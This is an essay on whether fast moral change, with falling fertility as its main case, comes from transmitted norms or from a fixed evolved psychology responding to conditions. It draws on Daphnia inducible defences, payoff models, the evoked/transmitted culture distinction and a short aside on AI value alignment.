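# Rapid moral change as the conditional expression of a fixed innate moral psychology

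## Two explanations of fast moral change

For much of history the average woman had five children or more. The worldwide figure was still about five in 1965, and it has halved since. In some countries the rate fell very quickly. South Korea's fell from 6.0 births per woman in 1960 to 2.1 in 1983, according to World Bank data published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (FRED, *Fertility Rate, Total for the Republic of Korea*). Iran's fell from 6.0 in 1986 to 2.0 in 2000 (FRED, *Fertility Rate, Total for the Islamic Republic of Iran*). China went from more than six to fewer than three in eleven years, before the one-child policy, according to Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate*. The same change took 95 years in the United Kingdom, starting in the nineteenth century.

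These are total fertility rates, meaning the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the birth rates of a single year. They can therefore change within a few years, before a generation of women has finished having children.

Iran is mostly Shia Muslim, and clerics governed it throughout its fall in fertility. Fertility also fell in mostly Buddhist Thailand, from 6.3 births per woman in 1950 to 2.5 in 1985, and in mostly Catholic Brazil, from almost six in 1965 to under three in 1999. A shared religious doctrine therefore does not explain why families became smaller in these countries.

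Moral attitudes can change quickly. In many rich countries, acceptance of homosexuality went from a minority view to a majority view within about a generation. There are two main explanations for such fast change. One is that people passed new moral ideas on to each other through preaching, schooling, argument, imitation and television. The other is that people's evolved moral psychology stayed the same and responded to new conditions, such as greater wealth or less danger. Family size is a good place to start comparing these explanations, because births are much easier to count than opinions. Family size isn't itself a moral opinion, but many moral opinions bear on it. These include duties to one's parents, religious commands to multiply, and views on contraception and on what women should do with their lives.

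### Why family size looks like a response to conditions

Researchers who study culture and evolution distinguish transmitted culture, which people learn from one another, from evoked culture, which arises because people with the same psychology meet the same conditions. Language is the usual example of transmitted culture, because the best predictor of the language you speak is the language your parents speak. *Evoked and transmitted culture models* (Hyafil and Baumard, 2022) gives the number of children per woman as a typical example of evoked culture. A woman's income, the support she can count on and the violence around her are important indicators of how many children she will want, and fertility fell from six children per woman to two in most middle-income countries, regardless of their earlier religious tradition or moral norms.

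It may seem odd that one unchanged psychology could produce both six children and two. A toy rule shows how. Suppose that parents everywhere want two children who live to adulthood. If only one child in three survives, they need six births. If nearly all survive, they need two. The rule is

births = 2 / (chance that a child survives)

and it is the same rule in both cases. Something like it probably did operate. Women in Europe before 1790 had between 4.5 and 6.2 children on average while populations grew only slowly, from which Our World in Data infers that 2.5 to 4.2 of those children died before they could have children of their own. Demographers use the term "hoarding" for extra births that insure against deaths the parents expect. Expectations trail the facts, and the economist Luis Angeles found a lag of about ten years between a fall in child mortality and the fall in births that followed.

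The toy rule is too simple. No improvement in survival can take parents who want two surviving children below two births. Yet South Korea's fertility rate reached 0.72 in 2023, and Iran's is now below 1.5, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's fertility rate falls below 1.5 as permanent singlehood rises sevenfold* (2025). The real rule must therefore have other inputs. Economists have proposed the cost of educating a child, the wages a mother gives up, and the loss of children's earnings once families leave farming.

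Some of the evidence for these inputs is experimental. In India the economist Robert Jensen arranged three years of job-recruiting help for young women in randomly chosen villages. The women took jobs or stayed in education, put off having children, and reported wanting fewer of them. Nobody had gone to those villages to preach small families. Jensen changed the women's opportunities, and their wishes changed too. (One could object that a job also brings new acquaintances with new ideas, and the experiment can't exclude that.)

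### Why norms matter too

Hyafil and Baumard grant that transmitted norms probably affect family size, and there is good evidence that they do. The clearest comes from Belgium, where the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe paired seventy French-speaking villages with neighbouring Flemish-speaking villages that had the same economic conditions. Births fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and on average twenty years earlier. If conditions alone determined family size, births should have fallen at the same time in both villages of each pair. The villages differed in whom people could talk to and what they could read. France had begun to have smaller families before any other European country, including richer and better-educated ones, and the new norm apparently spread more easily in French.

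Brazil offers a modern counterpart. The television network Globo expanded gradually across the country, so the economists La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea could compare places with and without its soap operas. Most of the leading female characters under 50 had one child or none. Exposure to Globo was associated with a drop of 0.5 percentage points in women's probability of giving birth, about the same as 1.6 more years of schooling would bring. The effect is real, but Our World in Data rightly calls the effects in such studies small compared with the total fall in fertility.

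*Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi, 2025) poses a harder problem for the view that conditions explain most of the change. In 2010, schooling and income per head could each account for about 60 percent of the differences in fertility between countries. But neither growth in income nor growth in schooling explains more than 7 percent of the differences in how far fertility fell between 1960 and 2010, and improvements in child and maternal mortality do no better. Most of sub-Saharan Africa became healthier without having many fewer children, while parts of Asia and Latin America had far fewer children than their progress would predict. Gobbi and colleagues attribute much of the gap to marriage and inheritance customs and to the spread of norms.

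This evidence doesn't refute the idea that small families are a response to conditions. Average income is a crude measure of what a particular couple sees around them, and a straight-line comparison would poorly capture a response that sets in at a threshold. But the evidence does mean that "typical example of evoked culture" describes the direction of the change better than its timing or size. The anthropologist Heidi Colleran's *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) suggests asking separately how small families originated, spread and persisted, because each phase may have had different causes. This distinction seems a useful correction to overly simple accounts on either side, including accounts of moral attitudes.

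### The general form of the two explanations

The toy rule has the same shape as the explanation from conditions in general. Let *A* stand for the moral attitudes of a population at some time, *M* for the psychological mechanism its members have inherited, and *C* for the conditions they live in at that time. Then

*A* = *f*(*M*, *C*)

where *f* is the rule by which the mechanism turns conditions into attitudes. If *C* changes within twenty years, *A* can change within twenty years, while *f* and *M* stay exactly as they were. This is what conditional expression means: an inherited trait takes different forms depending on cues from the environment. (Biologists call the rule linking environments to forms a reaction norm.)

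The transmission explanation holds that attitudes differ now because people have received different moral content, meaning different norms, verdicts and ideals. This also requires an inherited mechanism, since nobody can learn without some capacity to learn. But other people supply the verdict, just as a child's capacity for language leaves open whether she will speak Korean or Persian and other speakers settle that. On the explanation from conditions, other people don't have to supply the verdict.

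Hardly anyone believes in a pure form of either explanation. Hyafil and Baumard place evoked and transmitted culture on a single continuum, on which statisticians can try to estimate how much each contributes. *C* must exclude moral teaching, because if it included what the neighbours preach, any change would count as a response to conditions and the explanation would be empty. *C* can still include factual beliefs, even false ones learned from others. For example, a newspaper can convince its readers that enemies are about to attack without telling them how to treat foreigners. If the readers then become harsher towards foreigners, transmitted information has set off an evoked response.

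### What "innate" and "fixed" mean here

The explanation from conditions depends on an innate mechanism. In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers warns that it is a fallacy to equate "innate" with "unalterable". For example, bitter tastes are innately unpleasant, but people can learn to enjoy them.

Part of the trouble with the word "innate" is that it has several meanings. The philosopher Paul Griffiths distinguished three that people tend to confuse: a trait may develop in the same way across a wide range of environments, all members of a species may have it, or it may be an adaptation, meaning that natural selection has favoured it. A trait can have any one of these properties without the others. Griffiths concluded that scientists should drop the word. Carruthers keeps it and uses it to mean "unlearned", treating Griffiths's three properties as evidence that a trait is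 unlearned.

Here, an innate moral psychology means an unlearned mechanism that is typical of humans, though not identical in everyone, since people differ genetically. The mechanism is "fixed" only in the sense that it stays much the same over the period in question, while attitudes vary. Genetic change is too slow to explain shifts that happen within a few generations, and Iran's fertility rate fell from six children per woman to two in fourteen years.

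In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Our Moral Fate*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan (2020) criticizes much of the writing on the evolution of morality for missing this point. He uses "the moral mind" for the capacities that enable humans to have moralities, and separates it from the moralities it produces in different environments. Our ancestors may have had tribal moralities for most of our species' history, but that doesn't prove that the moral mind is itself tribal, just as large families in the past don't prove that humans have a fixed desire for six children.

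More generally, a *generator* is the mechanism that produces moral attitudes from conditions and experience. In the formula, the generator is *f* together with *M*. Moral content is the moral attitudes a group holds at a given time, however it acquired them.

### Attitudes, behaviour and law

Attitudes, the *A* in the formula, are easy to confuse with behaviour and law, which often change alongside them. A couple may have two children because they think large families are irresponsible or because they can't afford a third, and the birth statistics will be the same. Laws can change before attitudes do, or long after. Chinese families had already shrunk when the one-child policy began. In Buchanan's main example, ideas of human equality are old but have significantly affected law and institutions only in the last three hundred years or so.

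Evidence that a country abolished a punishment, or that its people began to behave more gently, is not enough to show that their moral attitudes changed, much less that their moral psychology responded to anything. A legislature can quickly change a law while most citizens' views stay the same.

### What depends on the answer

The two explanations imply different ways that moral change could reverse. If greater security made people more generous towards outsiders, and the underlying mechanism has not changed, then a return of insecurity should make them less generous again. Buchanan accepts this implication. If enough people live in harsh conditions, or believe that they do, they will tend to fall back on tribal responses, and politicians can encourage this by talking about particular threats. If new ideas caused the change, hardship by itself should matter less, and the change would be at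 risk if people stopped teaching those ideas or started teaching others. How fast a reversal could come depends on whether conditions set a person's attitudes in childhood or keep adjusting them for life.

A trend of this kind can reverse, as it did in Iran. The fertility rate there fell from 7.5 births per woman in 1960 to 5.9 in 1975, rose to 6.6 by 1980, and then began its long decline. The 1979 revolution changed both how Iranians lived and what their leaders told them, so the reversal fits either explanation.

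The choice between the two explanations also affects what someone would have to copy to reproduce human values. This has become a practical question in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. Many methods learn moral content from people's recorded judgments, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that they often treat those judgments as static even though people's moral preferences change. At Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn that alignment that does not adapt risks locking in current values. A different approach targets what produces the judgments. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, proposes reverse-engineering the innate reactions in the hypothalamus and brainstem that contribute to moral intuitions.

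If people's values are mostly transmitted, copying their content along with some ability to learn may be enough. If values are mostly conditional, a copy of their content records what the generator produced under one set of conditions, and it will go out of date when conditions change. For example, someone who had copied the normal size of a South Korean family in 1960 would have had the wrong number by 1983. Copying the rule behind the number is also difficult, since someone who had settled on the toy rule above would not have predicted the fall to 0.72.

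## How a conditional trait works and when it evolves

A rule that links conditions to outcomes is easier to study in an animal than in a family, because a biologist can change the animal's surroundings alone. The usual choice is the water flea *Daphnia*, a freshwater crustacean a few millimetres long. Many species grow spines, helmets or crests when the water contains chemicals from their predators, and little or no armour when it doesn't. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell use the water flea as a model for human morality. They suggest that when people detect signs of threat from other groups, they develop an exclusivist morality, which confines full concern to their own group. When such signs are absent, people can develop an inclusivist morality, which extends that concern to outsiders.

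### The water flea's reaction norm

Water fleas mostly reproduce without sex, so one mother can supply many genetically identical young. Some can be raised in clean water and others in water with measured doses of predator chemicals. A graph of their armour against the dose is the reaction norm for that genetic make-up. *Predator‐induced shape plasticity in Daphnia pulex* (Paplauskas, Morton and colleagues, 2024) is based on 518 photographs of young fleas at six dose levels, including zero. The young of this species grow "neckteeth", small spikes on a swelling at the back of the head, which hamper the midge larvae that eat them and can raise survival by up to 50 percent. Higher doses bring a stronger defence, but the three clones in the photographs changed shape in different ways as the dose rose, and one clone typically grows more neckteeth than the other two. The reaction norm therefore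 varies between lineages, so natural selection can act on it.

Biologists call the sign that sets off such a response a cue. An animal responds to the cue rather than to the danger itself, so it can miss a real danger or respond when there is none. In *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala*, Weiss, Leimann and Tollrian (2015) glued over the first antennae of some water fleas and put them in water with chemicals from backswimmers, insects that hunt them. The fleas began to respond only after they had moulted and shed the glue. In *Change in phenotypic plasticity of a morphological defence in Daphnia galeata*, Oda, Hanazato and Fujii produced the opposite mistake by pouring water from tanks of midge larvae into ponds that contained no larvae. The fleas there grew longer heads for their size, as if the larvae were present.

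Buchanan and Powell give the usual explanation for why water fleas don't wear armour all the time, which is that armour slows the animal down and takes energy to build. In *Reversibility of Inducible Defenses in Daphnia*, Herzog (2016) includes this kind of disadvantage among four conditions for an inducible defence to evolve: the danger must vary, the defence must work, the animal must have reliable information about the danger, and the defence must be a disadvantage when the danger is low. Without that disadvantage, permanent armour would do at least as well as armour grown only in response to danger.

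The costs have been hard to find. Herzog found that armoured *Daphnia magna* sink faster but fully compensate by swimming harder, and calculated that the extra effort takes less than 0.1 percent of their energy. Oda and colleagues found no reduction in egg numbers, speed of maturing or population growth, perhaps because their laboratory fleas had plenty to eat. *The costs of crest induction for Daphnia carinata*, however, reports a large cost. Building crests used resources equivalent to 60 eggs over a lifetime, and crested fleas bred later and survived less well, although they also grew larger and produced more eggs in later broods. For exclusivist morality, the cost would be the trade, marriages and alliances that people lose by fighting or avoiding their neighbours. This cost seems more plausible than one from drag on a flea, though nobody has measured its effect on number of offspring.

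### Switches and dials

Buchanan and Powell describe exclusivist morality as a toggle, but concede that a dial may be a better comparison. Just as a plant adjusts its growth by degrees to the angle of the sunlight, moralities can be more or less inclusive. They can also be inclusive in some respects and exclusive in others. Many species of water flea also respond by degrees, growing more armour when the concentration of the chemical is higher.

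Opinion surveys don't easily show whether each person's attitude changes abruptly or gradually. Suppose that everyone's attitude changes abruptly, but some people change after a slight improvement in safety and others only after a large one. As a country gradually becomes safer, its average attitude will change smoothly, just as it would if each person changed gradually. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow the same individuals over time.

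### When a plastic type beats a fixed one

Biologists call conditional expression "adaptive plasticity" if natural selection has favoured it because different forms suit different environments. An example with invented scores for success in leaving descendants shows when that can happen. Suppose that some people live among hostile neighbours and others among peaceful ones who want to trade. Under threat, exclusivist morality scores 10 and inclusivist morality scores 4, because generosity to raiders harms the giver. In safety, exclusivist morality scores 6 and inclusivist morality scores 10.

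We can compare a type that is always exclusivist, one that is always inclusivist, and a plastic type that reads a cue and adopts the morality it indicates. If the cue is right 90 percent of the time, the plastic type averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 under threat and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 in safety. If threat occurs half the time, its overall average is 9.5. The same arithmetic gives the other entries.

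| | Threat half the time, cues 90% right | Threat half the time, cues 60% right | Threat 95% of the time, cues 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exclusivist | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Always inclusivist | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Plastic | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.41 |

The plastic type has a clear advantage when cues are accurate, but its advantage over the fixed exclusivists disappears if cues are right only 60 percent of the time. If threat is nearly constant, the fixed exclusivists do better even with the same accurate cues.

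That last result holds because safe occasions are rare. If 950 of 1,000 occasions are dangerous and 50 are safe, the plastic type will see 95 false signs of safety and only 45 true ones, so lowering its guard will usually be a mistake.

The condition can be put generally. Let *p* be the share of the time that threat is present and *e* the chance that a cue is wrong. A wrong reading costs 6 under threat and 4 in safety, so the plastic type averages 10 − *e*(6*p* + 4(1 − *p*)), while the fixed exclusivist averages 10 − 4(1 − *p*). The plastic type does better when

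*e* < 4(1 − *p*) / (4 + 2*p*)

When threat is present half the time, the plastic type beats both fixed types as long as its cues are wrong less than 40 percent of the time. When threat is present 95 percent of the time, the cues can be wrong only about 3 percent of the time. If the cues are right 90 percent of the time, the plastic type beats both fixed types when threat is present between about 7 and 86 percent of the time.

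The example leaves out the energy it takes to maintain the senses and nerves needed to respond. If this upkeep lowered the payoff of responding by more than 1.5, the fixed exclusivists would win in the first column too. The example also leaves out how the payoff of a morality depends on which moralities the neighbours have.

Whatever the exact numbers, if conditional morality is an adaptation, our ancestors must have repeatedly met both threatening and friendly conditions, and the signs that told them apart must have been fairly reliable. Constant warfare would have favoured fixed exclusivists, and so would conditions in which nobody could tell a raiding party from a trading party until it was too late.

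### Evidence from bugs and ponds

Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, give the same two requirements for plasticity in general, uncertainty about conditions and cues that reduce it. If conditions stay constant or change very slowly, selection can adapt genes to them, and a fixed form does better. If conditions vary but no cue predicts them, plasticity doesn't help either. Parents may then do better by having varied offspring, so that some suit whatever conditions arise.

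A good example is the soapberry bug, which Carroll and Corneli studied in two American states. In Oklahoma, the ratio of males to females varies unpredictably with the climate, and males adjust how much they guard their mates to the ratio they have experienced. In Florida, the ratio is steadier, and males guard their mates by a fixed amount, which didn't change when the researchers varied the ratio in the laboratory. So even within one species, whether a population has the flexible rule can depend on how much its conditions have varied.

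Oda and colleagues tested more directly whether cues must be reliable. They set up nine outdoor ponds for about 70 days. Three received midge larvae, so the chemical was a true alarm. Three received only the chemical, a false alarm, and three received neither. The researchers then bred fleas from each pond in the laboratory and compared how strongly the descendants responded to the chemical. If cues must be reliable, responsiveness should have risen in the true-alarm ponds and fallen in the false-alarm ponds.

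One analysis found the rise but no significant fall, and another, using measurements at different ages, found the fall but no rise. The fleas from the true-alarm ponds looked more responsive than the other fleas because their heads were shorter in clean water, not because they were longer in treated water. Oda and colleagues interpret the results as support for the theory, which is generous. The experiment fits the idea that false alarms select against responding to alarms, but it is much weaker evidence for the role of variable conditions than the soapberry bugs provide.

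### Set early or adjustable for life

The payoff example doesn't specify when the plastic type reads its cue. It might read the cue once, in childhood, and keep the resulting morality for life, which would be a developmental switch. Or it might keep reading cues and changing its morality to match, which would be a lifelong switch (biologists call such traits facultative).

In a footnote in *The Space Between*, the philosopher of biology Ellen Clarke (2019) says she thinks Buchanan and Powell chose the wrong animal, because a water flea's state depends on a short window early in its development and then stays the same for life. She thinks their argument would work better if exclusivist morality could switch on and off throughout a person's life.

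The distinction is important, but Clarke's description fits only some armour in some species. Herzog moved adult *D. magna* between clean water and water with chemicals from tadpole shrimps, which prey on them. Within three moults, or about seven to nine days, the fleas' egg numbers and the length of their tail spines relative to their bodies matched those of fleas that had always lived in the new conditions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Formation and reversibility of inducible morphological and behavioral defenses in Daphnia magna*, found that adults also lose their defences against fish after the fish chemicals are gone. In Herzog's experiments on *Daphnia barbata*, most of the defences against tadpole shrimps reversed but the defences against backswimmers did not, so the same animal can have both reversible and irreversible switches.

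Herzog gives a rule for whether a conditional defence evolves to be permanent or reversible. Selection favours keeping a defence if its only drawback is the effort of building it, but favours dropping it when the danger passes if the drawback lasts as long as the defence does. By this rule, exclusivist morality looks like a candidate for a switch that stays reversible throughout life, since people who hold it keep losing trading partners every year.

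Whether a conditional trait evolves also depends on how well childhood conditions predict adult conditions. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity* defines the reliability of a cue partly by the correlation between conditions when the trait forms and conditions when selection acts on it. In the payoff example, suppose that threat is present half the time and a child judges current conditions correctly 90 percent of the time, but conditions have only a 62.5 percent chance of being the same in adulthood. The child's judgement then matches adult conditions only 60 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375), and a developmental switch does no better than fixed exclusivism. If conditions often changed within a lifetime, selection should have favoured people who could still change as adults.

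Many traits probably lie between those that become fixed early in life and those that stay flexible throughout it. Fawcett and Frankenhuis expect plasticity to decline gradually with age in fairly stable environments, because older animals have already gathered most of the information they need. They also expect animals that met consistent cues early in life to settle sooner than those that met contradictory ones. In species whose social life changes constantly, plasticity may have to last into old age. Males of the cichlid fish *Astatotilapia burtoni*, for example, can adjust their behaviour and physiology at any age, within minutes of a change in the make-up of their group.

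### What each kind of switch predicts

The two kinds of switch produce different patterns in opinion surveys. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that conditions before age 15 permanently settle a person's moral attitudes. A dangerous country becomes safe overnight, and a survey there covers equal numbers of people at each age from 18 to 77.

For the first three years the survey shows no change, because everybody old enough to take part had reached 15 before the country became safe. After that, one sixtieth of the sample changes each year as younger people enter and older people leave. Twenty years after the country became safe, 28 percent of the sample has grown up in safety. The share reaches 50 percent after 33 years and 100 percent after 63. Social scientists use the term cohort replacement for this kind of population change, which happens through turnover in the population's members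 without any individual changing.

If the trait can switch at any age, all age groups should change at about the same time, within the time it takes them to notice that life has become safer. This is called a period effect. The same person will give different answers before and after the change.

The contrast is even clearer if danger returns. If the switch is developmental, adults who grew up in safety should stay inclusivist through the crisis, while children who grow up during it should become exclusivist and remain so when surveyed years later, perhaps after the crisis is over. If the switch is lifelong, people of all ages should quickly become less inclusivist, then quickly become more so again once they feel safe.

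If plasticity declines with age but never disappears, surveys should show people of all ages moving in the same direction, with the young moving further. If Fawcett and Frankenhuis's reasoning about consistent cues holds for moral attitudes, people whose childhoods were partly safe and partly dangerous should change more as adults than people whose childhoods were consistently safe or consistently dangerous.

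If conditions affect attitudes only through a developmental switch, these predictions limit how fast attitudes can change. In the example, the switch can shift at most about 28 percent of the population in twenty years, even though conditions changed suddenly and completely. In reality, safety usually improves gradually, so attitudes would change even more slowly. If a country's attitudes change much faster than this limit, something besides childhood conditions must be contributing.

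However, the survey pattern can't show whether conditions or teaching caused the change. Teaching also produces cohort replacement if children learn new moral ideas at school and keep them for life, and a persuasive television campaign that reaches everyone at once also produces a period effect.

### Evolved response, general flexibility or by-product

Moral attitudes could vary with conditions even if natural selection had never shaped a rule connecting the two. People have no evolved response to mortgage rates, for example, but they respond to rate changes because they can learn and reason.

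Clarke suggests that hostility to outsiders might come from learning of this general kind. Close relatives do most of the child-rearing, often in fairly segregated societies, so children learn that they usually get what they want from people who look like them. This explanation would not require a special mechanism for detecting hostile groups.

The capacity might instead be a by-product of something else that selection favoured. In one version that Buchanan and Powell describe, the earliest humans lived in tiny family groups and rarely met anyone else, so an urge to cooperate with everybody would have done no harm. When groups grew and began to compete, cultural rules could have restricted this urge to insiders. Inclusivist morality would then be what remains when those rules loosen, and selection need never have favoured switching between inclusivist and exclusivist morality. Buchanan and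 Powell think this story is less likely than their own, but they point out that their case against a "hard-wired" exclusivist morality would hold even if it were true. The conclusion about our ancestors' environment would no longer follow, because the payoff argument applies only if the conditional response is itself an adaptation.

*Evolution of an adaptive, inducible defensive trait in a model crustacean* (2026) traces the helmet of the water flea *Daphnia sinensis* to a move from ponds into lakes, where the predator *Leptodora* lives. The pond form, which doesn't meet this predator, apparently can't grow large helmets. Two genes in the lake form carry strong marks of recent selection, and when researchers disabled either one, the fleas grew much smaller helmets. There is no comparable evidence for exclusivist morality in humans. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that the developmental pathway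 from signs of threat to moral attitudes is unknown.

Behaviour can still provide some evidence. If people have an evolved response to particular cues, those cues should affect them even after they have learned that the cues mean nothing, much as water fleas grow armour in response to signs of predators in a pond that has none. A learned response should fade as the cue repeatedly proves false. If exclusivist attitudes are only a side effect of fear or stress, frightened people should become less generous to their neighbours as well as to strangers. An adaptation to conflict between groups should instead make them more loyal to their neighbours and turn them against outsiders.

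## Evoked and transmitted culture, and how to tell them apart

Surveys can show whether a moral change came through new generations or through people of all ages changing their minds. New conditions or new teaching could produce either pattern, so telling these causes apart requires knowing more precisely what effects each would have. In 1992, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides distinguished evoked from transmitted culture and explained the difference with a thought experiment about jukeboxes.

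Suppose that aliens replace every person on Earth with an identical jukebox. Each one holds the same thousands of songs, a clock, a device that finds its position, and a circuit that picks a song according to the place, date and time. An observer would hear every jukebox in Rio playing one song and every jukebox in Beijing playing another, and the songs would change over the years, as fashions do. A jukebox moved from Rio to Beijing would switch songs as if it had adopted the local customs, even though no jukebox ever learns anything from another.

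The example shows that groups can differ without having been taught different things, even if human nature is much the same everywhere. Social scientists often infer that such differences must come from teaching, but identical machines can produce different outputs from different inputs, as genetically identical water fleas do in clean and treated water. The place and date also only select a song that already exists. If hostility to strangers is evoked in this sense, danger brings it out in people without teaching them how to be hostile.

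Tooby and Cosmides called their jukebox example "unrealistically extreme". They expected evoked and transmitted culture to work together. For example, a drought or a war puts many people in a new frame of mind, certain ideas then appeal to them and spread by word of mouth, and some older ideas lose their appeal. But the jukebox is memorable, and readers have sometimes mistaken it for the whole theory. In *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, Nettle and Heintz consider this unfair.

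### What the jukebox leaves out

Nettle and Heintz give three reasons why the jukebox is too simple, one of which is that experience changes the machine itself. When children learn to read, they reuse brain circuits that evolved for recognising objects, and end up with a reading mechanism that natural selection did not produce. A jukebox's circuits, by contrast, stay the same whatever songs it plays. If moral psychology is more like reading, then someone who grew up amid a feud may be responding to a different cue with a different mechanism.

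Unlike the jukeboxes, people also interact. What one person says and does becomes part of what others respond to, so chance meetings can have lasting effects. Two communities that differ only trivially today may have very different traditions in a few decades. People also have conflicting interests and unequal power, so the resulting tradition may be one that no individual would have chosen.

Finally, culture changes the conditions that later generations face. Institutions are Nettle and Heintz's clearest example, since a new set of rules changes which actions benefit each person. This makes it harder to explain moral change by people's conditions. Suppose preachers persuade the people of a region to give up blood feuds, and their grandchildren, growing up in safety, become more generous to strangers. The grandchildren's generosity may be an evoked response, but a transmitted idea produced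 the safety that evoked it.

Nettle and Heintz conclude that "Culture is always evoked, but also always epidemiological", meaning that it also spreads from person to person, as a disease does. Which language a child learns depends entirely on the people around her, but every child learns it with the same evolved capacities. Cooking combines tastes that all humans share with techniques that cooks learn from other cooks.

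This seems right, but the choice between the two explanations still matters. A capacity that every child shares can't explain why children speak different languages. Similarly, even if every moral attitude has both evoked and transmitted parts, we can still ask which part changed when a country's attitudes did.

In *Cultural Change*, the psychologists Varnum and Grossmann (2017) suggest that theories of cultural evolution explain *how* cultures change, by describing how ideas pass between people, while ecological theories explain *why*. Ecological theories identify pressures in the environment that evoke psychological shifts, and so can predict which changes will come. This account fits the drought example well, since drought makes people want new ideas and they get those ideas through conversation. But it does not easily explain cases in which the arrival of an idea itself causes the change.

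### One equation for both kinds of culture

The model of Hyafil and Baumard puts both kinds in one equation. Their running example is support for gender equality in societies of the past. Nobody surveyed those societies, so a researcher would infer the support from things people made, such as novels with important female characters (Baumard and colleagues have inferred social trust from portraits in much the same way). The candidate condition is income per head. If *T* is the strength of the trait in one society, then

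d*T*/d*t* = −ρ*T* + γ + λ*E* + ξ Σ *G*(*T*ₛ − *T*) + noise

The left side is the speed at which the trait is changing. The terms on the right are influences that add up.

- −ρ*T* is forgetting. If ρ is 0.05 a year and nothing else is going on, the society keeps about 95 percent of its attitude from one year to the next and loses half of it in about 14 years. A low ρ means that each generation hands the trait on faithfully.
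- γ is a constant push towards some default attitude. Since the zero point of the scale is usually arbitrary, researchers can often set γ to 0.
- λ*E* is the evoked part. *E* is the condition, such as income or safety, and λ is how strongly the trait responds to it.
- ξ Σ *G*(*T*ₛ − *T*) is diffusion from neighbours. For each neighbouring society *s*, the model takes the gap between the trait there and the trait here and multiplies it by *G*, the amount of contact between the two. The sum of these, times the diffusion rate ξ, pulls the society towards its neighbours, and the pull disappears when they all agree.
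- The noise stands for every other influence. A persuasive reformer at home would have to go here, because this version of the equation has no term for ideas that originate inside a society.

If conditions stay constant in an isolated society with γ = 0, the trait settles at λ*E*/ρ, and ρ alone determines how fast it gets there. If people reassessed their surroundings and changed their attitudes within a year or two, as a lifelong switch allows, λ and ρ would both be large. With a developmental switch, both would be small, because adults keep the attitudes they formed in childhood. In the equation, this persistence is indistinguishable from faithful teaching.

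### Two societies with the same curve

Two imaginary societies both start at *T* = 0, where *T* = 0 stands for a thoroughly exclusivist morality and *T* = 1 for a thoroughly inclusivist one. There is no noise, and γ is 0.

One society has no contact with its neighbours. Its ρ and λ are both 0.05 a year. Life there has been dangerous (*E* = 0), and then it suddenly becomes safe (*E* = 1). The equation becomes

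d*T*/d*t* = −0.05*T* + 0.05 = 0.05(1 − *T*)

The other society forgets nothing and pays no attention to conditions, so its ρ and λ are both 0. It has one neighbour, with *G* = 1 and ξ = 0.05. The neighbour has just become fully inclusivist and stays that way, so *T*ₛ = 1. The equation becomes

d*T*/d*t* = 0.05(1 − *T*)

The solution in both cases is *T* = 1 − e^(−0.05*t*). Both societies are 39 percent of the way to full inclusivism after 10 years, 63 percent after 20 and 86 percent after 40. People in the isolated society became more generous because they were safer, while people in the connected society took up their neighbour's ideas. No one could tell from the graphs alone which society was which, however accurate the surveys.

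Any mixture in which ρ and λ both equal 0.05 − ξ also follows this curve. A society with all three set at 0.025, for example, is half evoked and half transmitted, and its graph is identical to the other two. A single rising curve is therefore consistent with any split between the two influences.

The societies behave differently if conditions and neighbours change separately. The table gives the value of *T* at the end of each episode, rounded to two decimal places.

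| Episode | Isolated society | Connected society | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life becomes safe and the neighbour becomes inclusivist, for 20 years | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Life becomes safe for 20 years, neighbour stays exclusivist | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Neighbour becomes inclusivist for 20 years, life stays dangerous | 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Both change for 20 years, then danger returns for 20 while the neighbour stays inclusivist | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

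In the last row, the isolated society is returning to 0 and the connected one is approaching 1. The mixed society will settle at 0.5, so in this example the level at which an attitude settles after a reversal equals the share that comes from transmission.

### When conditions change and neighbours do not

Experiments come closest to the second row of the table. An earlier essay, *Beyond nature versus culture* (Nettle, 2009), discusses one on body size. People tend to prefer larger bodies in populations prone to food shortages and thinner ones in rich Western populations. Nelson and Morrison asked male students, either when they were hungry or after a meal, which body size they preferred in a partner. The hungry students preferred heavier bodies, and so did students whom the researchers had made to feel short of money. Nobody had told the students that their taste should change, and a few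 hours are hardly enough for a new tradition to form.

This is good evidence that the response exists, though a shift measured before dinner might account for only a small part of the difference between societies. Robert Jensen's experiment with recruiting services in Indian villages, which changed how many children young women wanted, is closer to real social change because it lasted three years and concerned important decisions.

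Nettle points out another prediction, which can be tested without changing anything. If conditions evoke a trait, the differences between rich and poor people within one society should resemble the differences between rich and poor societies. Body preferences fit this, since the poorest groups in Western societies prefer larger bodies than the richest groups do. The corresponding prediction for morality is that people in the dangerous districts of a safe country should think more like people in dangerous countries. But safe and dangerous districts may have had different traditions for generations, which could produce the same pattern.

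Frightening news is also hard to classify in practice, because in the data it could look like either a change in *E* or a message from a neighbour.

### When neighbours change and conditions do not

The third row of the table has a good historical counterpart, though it again concerns births. In 1877 a London court tried Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a book about contraception, and newspapers covered the trial widely. Fertility in Britain began to fall sharply at about that time. Beach and Hanlon, in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, found that fertility also fell among culturally British households in Canada, the United States and South Africa, relative to that of their non-British neighbours.

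An earlier draft, *Censorship, Family Planning, and the Historical Fertility Transition*, compares regions within Canada. Ontario and the Maritime provinces, unlike Quebec, had strong cultural ties with Britain. English-language newspapers reported the trial, while French-language ones did not. In England and Wales, births fell in places with more exposure to news of the trial, and the decline was among couples who already had at least two children.

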